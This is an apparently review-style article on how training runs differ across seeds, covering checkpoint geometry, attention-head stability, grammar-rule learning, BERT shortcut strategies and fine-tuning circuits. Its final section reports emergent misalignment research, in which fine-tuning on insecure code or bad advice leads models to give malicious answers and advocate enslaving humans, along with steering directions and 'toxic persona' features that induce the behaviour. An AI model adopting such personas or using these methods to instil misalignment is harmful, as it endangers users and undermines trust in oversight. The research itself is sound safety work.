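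The difference in measures also explains why Michaelov and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.93 between models from step 80 onwards, even though Fehlauer and colleagues saw the runs diverge during that period. Correlation mostly reflects which words each model assigns high or low probabilities, and all the models learn which words are common. KL divergence depends on the exact probabilities. Near step 1,000, two runs could still choose the same option in a multiple-choice test while their full probability distributions diverged.

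### A shared path for image classifiers

Runs can also look less alike than they are because they train at different speeds. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) corrected for this by comparing networks at equal progress towards the right answers, rather than at the same step. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in 2,296 configurations, which varied in architecture, size, optimiser, weight decay, data augmentation and seed, and saved about 70 checkpoints of each.

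They described each of the roughly 150,000 checkpoints by the probabilities it gave to the ten classes for all 50,000 training pictures. For one picture, the distance between two checkpoints with class probabilities p and q is

−ln Σ √(p(class) × q(class))

which is zero if the probabilities are the same. Mao and colleagues averaged this over the pictures, then looked for a space with few dimensions that preserved the distances between checkpoints. Although the predictions could vary in 450,000 dimensions, three captured 76% of the structure and fifty captured 98%. For predictions on test pictures, the figures were 63% and 95%.

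Runs with different seeds followed very similar paths. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but moved further along it with each training step.

Some similarity is inevitable, because the networks start near equal probabilities for all classes and, if they fit the training data, end near the true labels. But many paths connect these points. The networks did not take the shortest one, which would require learning every picture at the same rate, perhaps because they learned easy pictures before confusing ones. In another test, networks that had first fitted random labels started far from the usual path and quickly joined it.

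The fixed end point probably explains part of the contrast with language models. Each training image has one correct label, so any two networks that fit the data perfectly must agree on it. A text can continue in many ways, and a small model can't learn all the probabilities, so two runs can make different errors and still have equal losses. The result for images also concerns only predictions, not internal computations.

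### The same job in different places

In language models, the timing of a mechanism's formation varies less across seeds than its location. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds for each size. In every run, the strongest of these heads emerged around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, they appeared slightly earlier and became stronger.

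In the 14-million-weight model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Trott identified the heads only by their attention and did not ablate them, so some may have contributed little to the predictions. The timing is also approximate, because each early checkpoint is about twice as far into training as the one before. Biderman and colleagues cite a similar result by Rivière and Trott, who found that the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart were in different layers depending on the seed.

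In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the heads across copies of a model, rather than one type of head. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs, which had two to eight layers, and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small, which has twelve. For each head, they searched the same layer of each other copy for the head with the most similar attention pattern over 100 prompts. They then averaged these similarities over the copies to score the head. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

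In one eight-layer model, the average score was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least consistent, especially in deeper models. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly, so most of the inconsistent heads had not simply moved to another layer. These scores may overstate agreement, because several heads can match the same head in another copy. Some similarity is also automatic, since the first token of a prompt can attend only to itself.

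When Bali and colleagues switched from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, heads in the deeper models became more alike across copies, while the models' accuracy at predicting text hardly changed. Layers with larger weights had tended to be less consistent, so AdamW may have made heads more consistent by limiting the growth of the weights.

They also found that the running total to which all the heads add their outputs was more consistent than the heads were. Different sets of heads can apparently produce similar totals. However, they compared the totals using a different similarity measure, which ignores rotations of the activations, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

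Differences between whole circuits can also come from the method used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which an automated method found substantially different circuits when they ran it repeatedly on the same set of examples. Researchers should therefore check how much the method's results vary on one trained network before attributing a difference between circuits to the training seed.

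### Levels at which runs agree

How far training depends on the seed therefore depends on how closely one describes the result:

| What researchers compare | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Average loss and accuracy of language models | close, apart from occasional outliers |
| When stages and common types of head appear | close |
| Image classifiers' predictions at equal progress | close for the same architecture |
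| Language models' probabilities for frequent words | fairly close by the end |
| Language models' individual answers | moderate |
| Language models' probabilities for rare words | poor |
| Which layer or head does a job | often varies, especially in the middle layers |
| Individual weights | different, though reordering neurons can connect wide image networks |

A finding such as "previous-token heads form after about 2 billion tokens" is thus more likely to hold for another seed than one about a particular head in layer 3. Two runs that learn the same type of algorithm may still differ in the details, as modular-addition networks do in the frequencies they use. Runs with similar average scores may also have learned different rules.

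## Grammar tasks: when equally trained models learn different rules

English yes/no questions can show which of two rules a model has learned. To turn a statement into a question, a speaker moves an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "doesn't", to the front. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Here "does" is both. The rules disagree when another clause comes between the main subject and its verb:

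| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. |
| Linear rule | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical rule | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The training set contains only questions of the first, ambiguous kind, so a model can get them all right with either rule. On the second, unambiguous kind, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

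### How the training sentences affect the rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained six-layer transformers on this task, with 50 seeds for each version of the data. Every model answered the ordinary test questions perfectly. Besides questions, the training data could include statements that the model only had to repeat. These statements could contain an interrupting clause without showing how to turn such a sentence into a question.

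The repeated statements largely determined which rule the models learned. When all the statements were centre-embedded, with a clause between the main subject and its verb, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule, and no model trained on questions alone learned it either.

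Qin and colleagues think this is because right-branching sentences are easy to predict from neighbouring words. The verb comes straight after its subject, so word-pair frequencies are enough to predict it, and networks tend to learn such simple statistics first. In a centre-embedded sentence, the model has to track two subjects and two verbs at once. It can apparently use the same ability to find the main auxiliary in a question.

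Small changes in the mix had large effects. Making 1% of the repeated statements right-branching significantly reduced the chance that a model would learn the hierarchical rule. Models reliably learned the linear rule when 99% of the statements were right-branching and 1% were centre-embedded. Without the centre-embedded statements, they learned neither rule and scored about 25%, roughly what they would get by guessing.

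With mixed data, many runs never settled on a rule. To measure this, the researchers tested each run every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change from one test to the next. A run that scored 0%, 80%, 20% and 90% would have an average change of 70 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady even in runs where accuracy on the unambiguous ones swung widely.

In all five mixes tested, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. When 10% of the repeated statements were right-branching, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%. Many unstable runs ended in between, so the two groups were clear only when the unstable runs were excluded.

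A run can also be stable without following a general rule, if its training sentences are too alike. The researchers kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 but varied how many different grammatical structures they had:

| Different structures | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable | models memorised particular structures |
| 5–20 | unstable | often no consistent rule |
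| 50 or more | stable | hierarchical rule |

Models trained on only one structure applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with that structure or a similar one, and guessed on the rest. Training on mostly right-branching data produced the same three stages, except that models trained on the most varied data learned the linear rule. The variety of structures therefore affected whether models learned a general rule, and the type of structure affected which rule they learned.

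### Hierarchical rules that arrive late

A model can switch rules long after it has mastered the ordinary questions. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained models for 300,000 steps. When accuracy on ordinary questions levelled off, which is where earlier studies had stopped, average accuracy on the unambiguous ones was below 40%. By the end of training, it was nearly 90%. Earlier researchers had concluded that ordinary transformers could not learn the hierarchical rule, partly because they stopped training too soon.

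Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking. Unlike in ordinary grokking, the models could already answer new questions of the kind they had trained on. Late in training, they changed how they handled a different kind of sentence.

Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between the two types of training sentence. When one type dominated the data, the models learned the corresponding rule without a delay. On the original mixed dataset, all their runs scored 0% on the unambiguous questions when the training loss levelled off, so the models had first learned the linear rule. Accuracy then began to rise, but in many runs it swung up and down. An average over seeds, such as the one Murty and colleagues plotted, can therefore look much smoother than the individual runs.

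Among models with 2 to 10 layers, those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would explain this. The weights grew larger in every model, whether or not it learned the rule, unlike in modular addition, where they shrank as the network generalised.

A measure of how closely a model's computation resembled a tree was more useful, because it was highest at the best depth. However, the comparison covered only three depths for each task. Even models that never learned the hierarchical rule developed tree structures close to the correct grammar, so a model can have such a structure without using it for questions.

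### BERT models that match on one test and differ on another

These are small models trained on artificial sentences, with the examples that would distinguish the rules deliberately left out. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar pattern with ordinary data. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

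On MNLI's standard test, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. The researchers then used HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will answer that it does. On pairs like these, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

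The average on these pairs was 19%, where guessing would give 50%, so most of the models relied heavily on the shortcut. Even the best were unreliable. Scores were also spread over a wide range, rather than forming two tight groups as in question formation. Results on five of the test's six main categories were much more consistent.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested the same 100 models for linear mode connectivity, which means that loss stays low along the straight line between two models' weights. The five models that did best on word-overlap questions were well connected to one another, as were the five that did worst. But there was a barrier between the two groups: loss on ordinary MNLI questions rose along the line from a model in one group to a model in the other.

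They then grouped all the models by the barriers between them, without using the HANS scores. The models in the smaller group mostly relied on shared words. Those in the larger group used grammar more, but tended to use a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. Such a model would conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

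*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes grouping the models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to grouping them by loss basin (a region of low loss). Juneja and colleagues' own results are less clear-cut. Models near the edge of the better group behaved a little more like models in the other group, and the two groups also differed somewhat in their scores on ordinary MNLI questions.

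Fine-tuning many copies of one pretrained model is a way of forking a training run at the end of pretraining. In Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers, copies forked late enough ended up in the same low-loss region. The BERT results show that long shared training doesn't guarantee this when the task then changes. The barriers don't seem to come from differently ordered neurons, since a matching method from *Git Re-Basin* found no better ordering, though it could have missed one.

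Juneja and colleagues also followed models during fine-tuning on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Some models that relied on shared words and lay near the boundary between the two groups moved towards the better group, but models well inside either group moved further into it. More training of the same kind would probably not have changed these models' strategies, and an early checkpoint might have been enough to predict which strategy each would use.

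### Predicting the rule from attention

If models with equal test scores follow different rules, examining their internals might reveal which rule each will apply to new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of parentheses were balanced. As in Wang and Murfet's experiment, a model could classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The models differed in depth, number of heads, weight decay and seed, and all scored at least 99% on ordinary strings.

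On the excluded strings, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, some models followed one rule and some the other, to varying degrees. Another 18 models scored about 55%, close to chance, because they consistently accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from earlier in training. All 18 had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which might have removed the rule.

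To predict each model's rule, the researchers looked only at attention on ordinary strings. In the string "()))", the running count of opening minus closing parentheses is 1, 0, −1, −2. The last two positions break the nesting rule because the count is below zero. In some models, a head reliably gave such positions either more or less attention than the rest. The researchers predicted that these models would check the nesting.

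Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the excluded strings, as predicted. But the method missed about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings, because a model can also check nesting without such a head.

They also compared several ways of predicting the rule for models that had played no part in fitting the predictor. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

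| Basis for the prediction | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had results from similar models, the training settings predicted the rule better than attention did. Attention was more useful for a new combination of depth and weight decay.

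The method also worked for question formation, but less well. Li and colleagues examined 79 models that differed essentially only in random seed, and looked for attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary just before the model produced its question. The rates they report imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head favoured the hierarchical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one.

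A head can predict which rule a model follows without helping to carry it out. In the question-formation models, ablating the predictive heads made almost no difference. In the parenthesis models, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly. This weakened the nesting rule in models with one type of head but strengthened it in models with another, so the second type seemed to hinder the nesting rule even though it was associated with it.

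That surprising result appeared when they classified the heads by their attention on the excluded strings. When they instead used attention on ordinary strings, as they had for the predictions, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the heads of the second type behaved like the first type on the excluded strings, which may explain the difference.

Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, even in models whose answers to the excluded strings changed a lot. So an ablation that does no harm on familiar inputs is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

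### When an average hides two groups of runs

If some seeds learn a skill and others don't, the average score can rise without any improvement in the successful runs. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 60% as models get larger:

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
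| 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 90% |

The average at the top is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5, and at the bottom it is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 56. If a researcher tested only the smallest and largest of these models, the average would seem to jump, although successful runs score 90% at both sizes. With one run at each size, the score would be either 5% or 90%, and the size at which it jumped would depend partly on luck. Even three runs might mislead, because at a success rate of 10% there is a 73% chance that all three will fail.

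Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in small transformers that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit ones. They trained 200 seeds at each model size. As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose more gradually. The first successes appeared abruptly, once models had three layers or two heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. Researchers who train one model per size could therefore greatly overestimate how large a model has to be to learn the skill.

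The share of successful runs can also change abruptly. When Zhao and colleagues trained question-formation models with 80 seeds, the average score on unambiguous questions jumped from near 0% to about 80% once a tenth of the relevant training sentences favoured the hierarchical rule. Larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied. With data that mostly favoured the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

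To see whether copies of a larger language model would split into two groups, the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They trained 80 of these copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With a model three times as large, every copy learned the format.

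The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. This rules out the scoring rule as their cause, which Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of emergent abilities might have suggested. But these copies shared most of their pretrained weights, and they were divided by a skill that mainly involved format. The experiment doesn't show that separately pretrained language models would split in the same way. Most of the repeated Pythia runs had similar average scores.

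Biderman and colleagues connect such groups of runs to separate loss basins and different internal mechanisms. The evidence for each link comes from different models. The basins were found in fine-tuned BERTs, while the evidence for different mechanisms comes from attention patterns in small transformers. It would be a stronger test to look for the groups, the basins and the mechanisms in the same set of runs.

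## Fine-tuning: why narrow training can produce a broad change

Fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining, so it may be too short to build new mechanisms. A common hypothesis is that it mostly changes how much a model relies on each of its existing circuits. If so, training on one narrow subject could change the model's behaviour wherever it uses the same circuits.

### Circuits that survive fine-tuning

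Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simple memory task in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The language model Llama-7B read which box each of seven objects was in ("The apple is in Box F", and so on), then had to complete "Box F contains the". It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task.

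In the original model, a circuit of 72 attention heads could do the task as well as the whole network. Some of these heads detect the position of the right object in the text, and others use that position to fetch the object. In the arithmetic-tuned models, the same 72 heads alone reached about 88% of the full model's accuracy. A new search in these models found circuits of 175 heads, which included all or nearly all of the original 72 and worked in the same way. Prakash and colleagues then ran the same prompts through a tuned model and the original, and copied the outputs of the fetching heads from the tuned model into the original. This alone raised the original's accuracy to that of the tuned model.

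Fine-tuning can also add a small computation on top of an old ability. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a small model first learned mainly to count the a's in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count the b's, using strings that always had one more b than a. The easiest solution was to keep counting a's and add one. The model apparently did this, since removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's. The researchers call such an addition a wrapper.

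A wrapper can make a model seem to have lost an ability it still has. Jain and colleagues also tried to train plot twists out of small models that write children's stories. After one version of this training, only 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same as for a model pretrained on data without twists. Thirty steps of training on twists raised this to 56% in the first model but only 31% in the one pretrained without them. How well the old abilities survive depends partly on the fine-tuning's learning rate, as higher rates sometimes damaged them more.

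Some habits of chat models may also come from circuits formed in pretraining. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. Most base models, which have had only pretraining, already did this in plain text. Fine-tuning a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such hints, made it do the same in a chat format. Restoring the outputs of eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 54–73% of these answer changes. Later reinforcement learning increased the hints' influence in 12 of 13 comparisons.

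Most of this evidence comes from tasks the base model could already do. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose mathematical tasks that the base models performed badly on. During fine-tuning, the connections in the circuits changed two to three times as much, proportionally, as the heads and MLPs they joined. They conclude that fine-tuning built new circuits, largely out of existing parts. Part of the difference is automatic, though, because a head stays in a circuit as long as any of its connections does.

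A new training objective can cause a larger reorganisation. Kong and colleagues compared ordinary language models with versions retrained to fill in hidden words. On the number puzzle, the two versions shared only 1–3% of their most important connections. Reweighting seems to describe fine-tuning best when the model already has an ability close to the one it needs.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes advocated enslaving humans. The researchers called this surprisingly broad change emergent misalignment.

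*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code written for a harmless educational purpose. The educational control is more informative because its code was also insecure. The affected models seem to have learned something from the flaws being inappropriate in context, as well as how to write them.

To measure the effect, researchers ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. In a common version of this test, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

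In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. Misalignment also emerged when reinforcement learning rewarded a model for wrong answers, so it doesn't require copying bad answers written by someone else. Misalignment was about as strong after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the cause is not simply a loss of safety training.

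The effect is common in open-weight models too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four of them, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

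### A direction that several models share

Many of these experiments use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a small addition. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes a weight matrix W to

W + b aᵀ

where a and b are vectors. The adapter measures how far its input points along a, then adds that multiple of b to the output. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

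Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest set-up that still produces emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that the team reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion weights, and with a single rank-1 adapter on one matrix. A model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. So a very small change to the weights can have broad effects.

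In a companion study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a model's average activations during misaligned answers and subtracted its average activations during aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned. Removing the same direction from several models fine-tuned on different data made them better aligned.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also use the same attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion weights and ranked 368 heads in each by how strongly they pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for every copy. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what those heads would have produced in the original model:

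| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, though the test used only nine questions. All three copies also started from the same model, so some overlap is unsurprising. Finding equivalent heads in separately pretrained models would be stronger evidence of a general mechanism.

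### Does the direction rotate suddenly?

Turner and colleagues also reported a phase transition during fine-tuning, in which the direction learned by a rank-1 adapter rotated suddenly as misalignment emerged. To detect a rotation at step t, researchers compare the adapter's vector v with its values five steps earlier and later, by taking the cosine of the angle between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

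The cosine is −1 if v moves in a straight line, 0 if its path turns through a right angle, and +1 if the path doubles back on itself.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment but not its link with the rotation. They trained a 14-billion-weight model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The cosine spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the model's behaviour did not change at the same time. In later phases the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This is only a partial failure to replicate, because they appear to have compared the spike in one adapter with behaviour produced by a larger one.

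The threshold for counting an answer as misaligned may also exaggerate how suddenly the behaviour changes, as all-or-nothing scoring does for some emergent abilities.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally. Soligo and colleagues (2026) produced such a narrow solution by adding a penalty during fine-tuning, then compared it with the broad solution that ordinary fine-tuning finds. The broad solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a given size of weights, and more stable when perturbed. *Follow the Gradient* adds that the broad solution had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

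A small calculation shows how efficiency could favour the broad solution. Suppose a model has one internal signal of strength 1 that is active only for medical questions, and another of strength s that is active for questions on every subject. Fine-tuning has to raise the logit of harmful medical answers by 4, using a weight v on the medical signal and a weight u on the shared one:

su + v = 4

Gradient descent from zero changes u and v in the ratio s to 1, which leads to the solution with the smallest weights. The narrow solution has to set u to 0 and v to 4, so its squared weights always add up to 16:

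| Strength of the shared signal, s | Squared weights, broad solution | Rise in harmful logits on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

A stronger shared signal makes the broad solution more efficient and spreads the harm further. Training on the medical data doesn't penalise this spread, because the data contains no questions on other subjects. Varma and colleagues also explain grokking by efficiency, but in grokking the efficient circuit generalises in the way people want.

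Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a better-aligned solution without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules, and looked for a run with both lower training loss and better alignment than another. The largest alignment advantage they found shrank as they tested more questions, so it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

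Efficiency and stability therefore plausibly explain why fine-tuning finds the broad solution first. They don't explain why the model has a strong signal connecting bad medical advice with wanting to rule the world. That connection must come largely from earlier training, since the fine-tuning data covers only medicine.

### Personas from pretraining

OpenAI proposes that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. In this account, strengthening a malicious character lowers the fine-tuning loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

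To look for these personas, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. From its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions rose most after harmful fine-tuning. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest feature activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others activate on sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

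This "toxic persona" feature could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code, but the feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%. Because these were separate models, the results don't show that the feature's activity would rise before misalignment appeared during a single training run.

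Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open-weight models. In the largest, adding one feature for a harmful persona produced 62% misaligned answers, more than any of their fine-tuning did. This feature was among the 200 that had risen most during fine-tuning, but features chosen at random from that group almost never had the same effect. How much a feature rose did not predict how well it controlled behaviour, so a feature that changes a lot isn't necessarily a cause of the misalignment.

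They also searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these stories did not reliably produce misalignment, as might be expected if misalignment comes from strengthening a villainous persona. Training did change behaviour after a language model turned the same material into questions and answers. The persona may matter only if the model learns it as a way for the assistant to answer, or the phrasing of machine-written text may play a part.

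Human-written data can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with human-written data, the safety-trained GPT-4o became noticeably misaligned only when its answers were also becoming incoherent.

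### How easily the change reverses

Wang and colleagues undid most of the misalignment from insecure code with 35 steps of training on either secure code or correct health advice. Afterwards, the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Apparently the health advice suppressed the broad misbehaviour more than it suppressed the coding habit, so a model can end up close to the narrow solution if some of its training data covers other subjects.

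Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after only 40 examples of good financial advice, and their model was then harder to make misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again. In the first experiment, the model may have been responding partly to the length of the answers rather than their content. This doesn't necessarily apply to OpenAI's experiments, which used different data.

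*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a study in which the measured rates of misalignment also shifted substantially when the same answers were scored with different judges or thresholds. The standard test also failed to separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, so some answers that appear malicious may result from that loss. The paper still treats the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but describes the reason for such broad generalisation as contested.
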